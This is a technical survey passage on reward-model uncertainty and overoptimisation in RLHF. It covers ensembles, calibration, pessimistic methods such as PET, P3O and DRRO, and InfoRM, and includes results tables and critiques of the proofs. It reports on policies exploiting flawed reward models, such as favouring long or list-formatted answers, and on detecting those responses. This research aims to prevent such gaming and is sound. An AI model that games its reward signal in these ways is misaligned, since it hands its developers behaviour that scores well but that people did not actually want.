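Five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each has to read every response that the policy writes during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes this overhead as prohibitive for online RLHF with large models. Cheaper methods share more of the network between members:

| Method | What differs between members | Models in memory | Full passes per response |
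|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | Everything, including pretraining | K | K |
| Finetune ensemble | Fine-tuning seed or data | K | K |
| LoRA ensemble | Small added weights | 1, plus K sets of added weights | K |
| Shared backbone | Final layers | 1, plus K small heads | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer | No separate members | 1, plus one matrix | 1 |

LoRA reduces the memory an ensemble needs, since a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 0.8% as many parameters as the matrix. It does not reduce scoring time, because the network still has to process the response once for each member. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares LoRA ensembles with small heads on a shared network and with a version of dropout. This version randomly switches off some of the final features each time the model computes a reward, and the spread of the results serves as the uncertainty estimate.

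When ensemble members share a backbone, adding another requires almost no extra computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a network with three linear heads against three separate reward models and ordinary PPO. The reward model and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Ordinary PPO overoptimised over 15 epochs, and the three-headed model reduced this overoptimisation. The paper justifies using three heads by saying that Coste and colleagues found no gain from more, but they had reported a noticeable gap between three and four.

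Sharing a network also removes diversity. If the shared network is frozen and its linear heads are trained on the same data, a small penalty on the size of the weights gives the loss a single minimum. All the heads would then converge to the same weights, whatever their starting points, and would no longer disagree. Heads need different data, extra layers or early stopping to remain distinct.

A Bayesian last layer replaces the heads with a calculation on frozen features, much like the linear confidence bound. It approximates uncertainty about the final weights with a normal distribution with covariance matrix $V$, so the reward of a response with features $\phi$ is normally distributed with variance $\phi^\top V\phi$. The variance rule is exact under this approximation. With 4,096 features, the calculation takes about 17 million multiplications per response, compared with about 7 billion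 per token to run the network. Unlike an ensemble trained on identical data with different seeds, it accounts for how few comparisons a reward is based on. But like the linear bound, it leaves out uncertainty about the features, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining was the more important source of disagreement.

### Calibration and how to check it

A variance penalty is useful only if the variance is large where the reward is wrong. A reward model's predictions are calibrated if the first response wins about 70% of the comparisons in which the model gives it a 70% chance. To check this, developers group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with the actual share of wins. For an ensemble, they first average the members' predicted probabilities.

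The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, predicting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while predicting 50% or 90% gives 0.25. The score therefore penalises both too little and too much confidence.

Hahami and colleagues recommend training with the Brier score on labels that record how confident the annotator was. Ordinary labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. If annotators always choose the response they consider slightly better, the reward model learns a large difference where there is only a small one. Developers can obtain graded labels by asking a language model for its confidence. The labels matter more than the choice of score, because the usual Bradley-Terry loss also rewards accurate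 probabilities when the labels are graded.

Calibration on held-out comparisons does not guarantee calibration on the trained policy's responses. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained behaved almost identically on ordinary test data but diverged after optimisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a conformal reward model with theoretical coverage guarantees. Conformal methods use a reserved dataset to set the width of an interval so that it contains the outcome at a chosen rate. The standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the reserved ones, but policy training tends to break that assumption.

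The most direct check is to have annotators compare some of the trained policy's own responses. With the ten models above, the average predicted chance that C beats B is 82%, or about 16 wins in 20 comparisons, but C's true reward of −1 implies about five. If all ten models wrongly gave C a score of 3, disagreement between them would not reveal the error, but the comparisons would, because the models would predict 19 wins and C would still win about five.

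### Uncertainty penalties in DPO

An ensemble can also supply an uncertainty penalty for DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract an uncertainty $u(y)$ from each reward in the RLHF objective and derive the DPO loss again. This adds $u(y^+) - u(y^-)$ to the difference inside the logistic function. If the preferred response $y^+$ is more uncertain than the rejected response $y^-$, the gradient shrinks and the policy moves less towards $y^+$. If both are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel.

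To avoid this cancellation, Houliston and colleagues instead multiply each reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty. The multiplication is pessimistic only for positive rewards. A factor of one half turns a reward of 2 into 1, but it also turns −2 into −1, which makes an uncertain bad response look better. The normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels either, and they treat $Z(x)$ as close to 1.

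The experiment used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), fine-tuned on a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Five small reward models provided the uncertainty estimates. The table gives the average reward of the responses on 500 test prompts and on the 50 prompts whose recorded responses had the most uncertain reward estimates. Both penalties were set to their middle strength.

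| Training | All prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| DPO, uncertainty subtracted | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| DPO, reward multiplied | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The multiplied version scored 0.1 higher than DPO, about a fifth of the gap between the dataset's preferred and rejected responses. The evidence is weak, because the same five reward models supplied the penalties and scored the results, and they predicted only 67% of held-out preferences correctly. Each had trained on 90% of the data, and samples that overlap this much would make the estimates differ by only about a third of their true standard error. The penalty applies only to recorded responses, so it does not directly lower the probability of the unfamiliar responses that DPO may shift towards.

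### Distilling a policy from several reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep DPO's simple training but replace the preference labels with scores from an explicit reward model, which they train first. They then train the policy with a squared loss so that, for each pair of responses, the difference in the policy's implicit rewards matches the difference in the reward model's scores. The scores can be computed once in advance. Because they are finite, the loss does not push the policy to drive a rejected response's probability to zero.

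The pessimistic version uses a set of reward models and seeks the policy with the best worst-case gain over the reference policy. In practice, its loss matches the policy to whichever reward model best fits that policy on each batch, and adds a forward KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. The ideal form of this procedure does not solve the worst-case problem exactly for every finite set, although Fisch and colleagues state that it does. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1. The best worst-case policy is the reference policy, and neither model's optimal policy matches it. As with RPO, the equivalence requires a set for which the maximum and minimum can be swapped.

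Fisch and colleagues tested the method on a deliberately biased dataset of Reddit summaries. They relabelled the comparisons using an "oracle" reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won in a chosen share of them, from 20% to 80%. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with only the forward KL penalty added, which is VPO's loss with the reference policy for calibration, did no better than distillation. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the differences were small. The ensemble method beat the initial policy 65.8% of the time,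 compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO.

The ensemble succeeded on the biased data because Fisch and colleagues knew length was the problem and built reward models that differed in their response to it. During training, the policy often matched the reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the data. When they instead built the ensemble from successive checkpoints of a single reward model, they found no improvement.

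## PET: training a pessimistic reward model and dropping the KL penalty

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead take a single reward model, find the responses it scores highest, and lower those scores unless the preference comparisons support them. They call this pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) and claim that developers can then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. Their experiments on two small tasks support the claim. Their theory does not cover a policy trained without the penalty, and in the three-response example such a policy may choose the worst response.

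### Training the reward model against best-of-n sampling

PET starts from the maximum-likelihood reward. Let $\pi_r^{(n)}$ be best-of-n sampling from a fixed base policy under the reward $r$. PET then minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_r^{(n)}}[r] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] + \lambda\,\bar\ell(r),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss per comparison. A smaller $\lambda$ means more pessimism. Each training step works as follows:

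1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one response from the reference policy.
3. Subtract the reward of the reference response from that of the kept response, and add $\lambda$ times the loss on a batch of comparisons.
4. Change the reward model's weights by one gradient step to reduce this total.

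The game is similar to APPO's, but PET doesn't need to train a policy at this stage, whereas APPO has to train one while the reward keeps changing. Best-of-n sampling chooses the response with the highest reward among the $n$ drawn, so it solves the inner maximisation over selection rules exactly for those responses. The gradient also doesn't need to account for the selection, because a tiny change in the rewards doesn't change which response is chosen unless two are tied for the highest reward.

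Generating 64 responses per prompt takes the most computation. Since the base policy never changes, developers could generate the responses once and only rescore them as the reward model changes.

### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

The theorem compares best-of-n sampling under the PET reward with best-of-n sampling under any other reward in the class, using the same base policy and the same $n$. It assumes that the class contains the true reward, that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and that training finds the exact minimum. With $N$ comparisons and a $\lambda$ that grows as $\sqrt N$, the loss in true reward, without a KL term, is at most

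$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{6\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}}{4\sqrt N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class and $C$ is FREEHAND's coverage factor for the comparison policy. If rewards span 3 points, $C = 1$ and the class has a million functions, 100,000 comparisons give a bound of about 0.48 at 95% confidence.

This is RPO's bound without its KL term, and Xu and colleagues infer that the KL penalty in RPO only adds unnecessary caution. But RPO's proof also uses the penalty. The proof requires the final reward to be the least favourable one for the final policy, with that policy held fixed, whereas PET minimises over rewards while the policy changes with them. The two solutions agree at a saddle point, where changing the policy alone cannot raise the objective and changing the reward alone cannot lower it. RPO reaches a saddle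 point because its KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique and its reward class is convex-like. PET's theorem assumes neither condition.

The three-response example illustrates this with the reference policy as the base policy, 510 comparisons and $\lambda = 10$, the value Xu and colleagues used. Under the original estimates, best-of-64 sampling chooses C 47% of the time and earns 0.05. PET lowers C's reward as long as it exceeds A's. If C's reward falls below A's, best-of-64 sampling almost never chooses C, but the reference policy still gives C 1% of the time, so raising C's reward then improves the objective. Training settles where A and C are tied, at about 0.76.

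Without a penalty, maximising this reward does not favour "always A", which earns 1, over "always C", which earns −1. A KL penalty with β = 0.25 breaks the tie in favour of the common response, and the policy then answers A 94% of the time and earns 0.92. Breaking ties at random in best-of-64 also works, earning 0.96. A neural network is unlikely to produce exact ties, but with near-ties, small training errors would determine the choice.

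### Experiments with and without the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia models with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model, judged each summary against one written by a person. With best-of-n sampling, the PET reward won more often than the ordinary reward at every sample size:

| Samples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET reward, win rate (%) | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
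| Ordinary reward, win rate (%) | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |

These results do not show that PET prevented overoptimisation, because the ordinary reward's win rate was still rising at 128 samples. The PPO runs are a better test:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | none | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | 0.05 | 36.0 | 11.6 |
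| PET | none | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training failed badly on the ordinary reward but not on the PET reward. The PET policy performed well even after moving far enough from the reference policy that developers would usually expect overoptimisation. PET therefore made the penalty unnecessary on this task. However, its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of ordinary PPO with the penalty, so the results don't show that the penalty had much limited ordinary PPO's performance.

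The second task was to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. The same language model labelled the comparisons and scored the continuations, so its scores count as the true reward. The last column gives the share of summaries for which the judge preferred PET with PPO and no KL penalty to the method in that row.

| Method | Summaries, win rate against people (%) | IMDB, positive sentiment (%) | Summaries, PET's win rate (%) |
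|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.6 | 89.6 | 72.0 |
| Best-of-n, ordinary reward | 32.0 | 90.7 | 61.6 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 | 50.1 |
| RPO | 34.0 | 93.5 | 58.4 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 | 52.8 |
| PET with PPO, no KL penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 | – |

PET scores highest on both tasks, but it is practically tied with DPO in direct comparison. Its lead on IMDB is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second random seed and reported a mean of 96.1 over the two runs, with a standard error of 2.2. This implies that the second run scored 93.9, below DPO's 95.0.

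### Whether the KL penalty can go

The case for dropping the KL penalty starts from the fact that it limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy but does not correct the reward estimate. However, the penalty also keeps the model's outputs varied and fluent, and theorems show that it can be enough when staying close to the reference is part of the goal.

The paper also claims that PET corrects the reward where data are thin, but this depends on the reward class. If the network cannot lower the reward of a bad response without fitting the comparisons worse, the loss term penalises the correction. A preference for long answers could therefore persist if longer answers won more often in the data. The later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model was biased towards long responses, while the PET model showed little such bias.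 This is encouraging because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not prevent this error.

The correction also depends on the search for exploiting policies. Best-of-64 sampling can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the base policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most about 3.2. The PPO policy reached a divergence of 114, which means that its responses are typically about 10⁴⁹ times as likely as under the reference, or about ten times as likely per token in a 50-token summary. PET would almost never have sampled such responses during fine-tuning, so their rewards could have fallen only because the network generalised from the responses it did sample. It generalised well enough on summaries, but Xu and colleagues trained PPO for only one epoch, and a longer run or a stronger optimiser might find responses that the search missed. Even a perfect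 search would leave ties like the one between A and C.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty relative to a reference policy, while many other regularisers appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

### P3O: preferences that no single reward explains

PET assumes the Bradley-Terry model. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) instead applies pessimism to a general preference function $p(y_1,y_2)$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. This function can represent cyclic preferences. The work first appeared as *P3O*, short for Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization.

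The aim is a policy that does well against its strongest opponent under the least favourable preference function that fits the data. Strangely, applying this aim directly can lead the policy to choose a response that the data doesn't cover. Suppose that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and that annotators never compared $y_3$ with either. An opponent can answer with $y_3$, and under the worst plausible preference function, $y_3$ always beats $y_1$. A response always ties with itself, so the policy can avoid losing every comparison only by sometimes answering with $y_3$ too. The pessimistic policy therefore answers with $y_3$ half the time, whereas a reward-based method would give $y_3$ a low score and avoid it.

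Gupta and colleagues solve this by limiting the opponent to policies that the data cover. For these policies, the average squared difference between two plausible preference functions is at most $C$ times what it is on the data. If plausible functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average on the data, the learned policy's probability of being preferred to any covered policy is at least

$$\tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

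The theorem requires a difficult search, so the practical algorithm makes several approximations. It replaces the limit on the opponent with a KL penalty, and the set of plausible preference functions with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood one. The policy trains by gradient ascent against a moving average of its past versions, while the preference model trains to make the policy lose. One approximation maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, so raising the bound may not raise the objective. Because the policy also keeps its own KL penalty, P3O shows that pessimism can reduce the need for a strong penalty, but not that developers can remove it.

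Gupta and colleagues tested P3O and PRPO, a version of P3O that uses a Bradley-Terry reward. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) and Nash-EMA, which is based on a similar preference game but without pessimism. The table compares the methods' best checkpoints by win rate, in percent.

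| Opponent | Summaries, P3O | Summaries, PRPO | Helpfulness, P3O | Helpfulness, PRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65 | 60 | 69 | 62 |
| REINFORCE | 63 | 58 | 54 | 46 |
| Nash-EMA | 66 | 58 | 33 | 24 |

The two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, won clearly on summaries. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA beat both and REINFORCE beat PRPO, but these two baselines wrote answers 40–50% longer. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. When the judge also had to value conciseness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

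The summaries also support the claim that KL distance is a poor measure of overoptimisation. REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, but its summaries became too long, while those from P3O and PRPO kept the average length of the preferred summaries in the data. The language-model experiments do not test the limit on the opponent separately. The reference policy resembled the policy behind the data, so Gupta and colleagues turned off the extra penalty that would have distinguished the two.

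### Robust regret: a less cautious worst case

Pessimism can also lower reward. Buckman and colleagues describe a trade-off in which reducing overestimation adds underestimation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method called DRRO to reduce this loss of reward. A standard robust method maximises worst-case reward. DRRO instead minimises worst-case regret, which is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same plausible reward function. If every policy does badly under some reward function, that function lowers the worst-case reward but adds little regret.

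They define plausible rewards using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. For a single prompt, this simplifies to a budget: the adversary may change the rewards of the responses by a total of at most $\delta$. The worst-case regret of a policy is then

$$\delta + \max_y\big[\hat r(y) - \delta\,\pi(y)\big] - \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r].$$

The adversary uses its whole budget to raise the reward of one response that has a high estimated reward but that the policy rarely gives. To guard against this, the policy moves some probability from the top response to its closest competitors. As $\delta$ grows, lower-ranked responses also receive probability, until the policy is nearly uniform.

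In DRRO, the KL divergence measures how much hedging the policy needs. For any $s > 0$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|\hat r - r^*|\big] \le \frac1s\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{s|\hat r-r^*|}\big]\Big].$$

Reward errors may therefore be larger for a policy that has moved further, so Wang and colleagues increase $\delta$ with the KL divergence instead of adding a KL penalty to the objective. They treat the last term as a constant, although it depends on the unknown errors. The inequality gives only an upper bound, and a move towards well-measured responses raises the KL divergence without raising the error. In the three-response example, "always A" has a KL divergence of 0.69 and no error.

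Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated rewards rank all responses correctly, DRRO earns at least as much true reward as the standard robust method. The standard method penalises a policy for concentrating on any response, while DRRO keeps most of the probability on the top-ranked response. This hurts when the ranking is wrong. In the three-response example, C has the highest estimate, so DRRO answers C more often than A at every finite $\delta$. With $\delta = 4$ it answers C 75% of the time and earns −0.5, and with $\delta = 10$ it does so half the time and earns −0.2. The standard method earns 0 for any $\delta$ above 2. Both do worse than the untrained reference policy because one budget covers all the responses to a prompt, however many comparisons each has.

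To train a language model, Wang and colleagues modify GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They add a bonus for high-scoring, low-probability responses. The main version, "soft" DRRO, spreads the bonus over several sampled responses, and the budget grows with the KL divergence. The "hard" version gives the bonus to a single response.

The experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on dialogue prompts, using a small reward model for training and a larger "gold" reward model for evaluation. The two reward models ranked 85.7% of pairs the same way. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as an improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five runs.

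| Method | Peak gold reward | Training reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with an uncertainty penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
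| Standard robust method | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The gap between soft DRRO and the standard robust method supports the argument about excessive caution, since both used the same information to set their budgets. The ranking of the other methods is less reliable, because all the established remedies scored below plain PPO, which may mean they needed different settings. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set DRRO's initial budget and a stronger reward model to tune its other settings. The training losses contained no KL penalty, so the benchmark does not show whether DRRO beats ordinary RLHF with a well-chosen penalty.

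### InfoRM: measuring distance in the reward model's own features

A KL penalty increases whenever the policy changes its wording, even if people would value the new text equally. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes to measure distance in a space that ignores such differences. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector $h$. Training keeps the information in $h$ that predicts preferences and removes as much of the rest as possible. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors over responses from the supervised model. The penalty grows with the Mahalanobis distance,

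$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

which measures how unusual a response is, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Computing it takes one small matrix product per response and no ensemble.

The paper claims that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism in the compressed space. The confidence bound for linear rewards shows how this can happen. If the supervised model wrote both responses in every comparison, the feature differences have covariance $2\Sigma$. A response's uncertainty relative to the average response is then proportional to $D(h)$, so subtracting a multiple of $D(h)$ gives the per-response lower bound.

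This argument holds only if the true reward is linear in $h$ and the encoder that produces $h$ is fixed. InfoRM learns its encoder from the same comparisons, so the penalty omits uncertainty about the features. If other models wrote the compared responses, $\Sigma$ also describes the wrong data, which is the problem Barla and colleagues found with χPO. Like the KL and chi-squared penalties, $D(h)$ does not depend on how many comparisons support an estimate.

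If each response in the three-response example has its own feature, the distances are 1.0 for A, 1.02 for B and 9.95 for C. With any penalty weight above about 0.22, A ranks above C, and the gap between A and B barely changes.

The paper also uses the distance to detect overoptimisation. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so developers can flag responses that would be rarer than one in a hundred under the supervised model. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. Real responses may form separate clusters by topic or format, in which case the one-in-a-hundred rate would be wrong.

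Good responses can also be outliers. If the learned reward is linear in $h$, a response whose reward is five standard deviations above the supervised model's average must have a distance of at least five, whether or not that reward is accurate. The penalty therefore discourages large, real improvements as well as errors, and only new comparisons could tell them apart.
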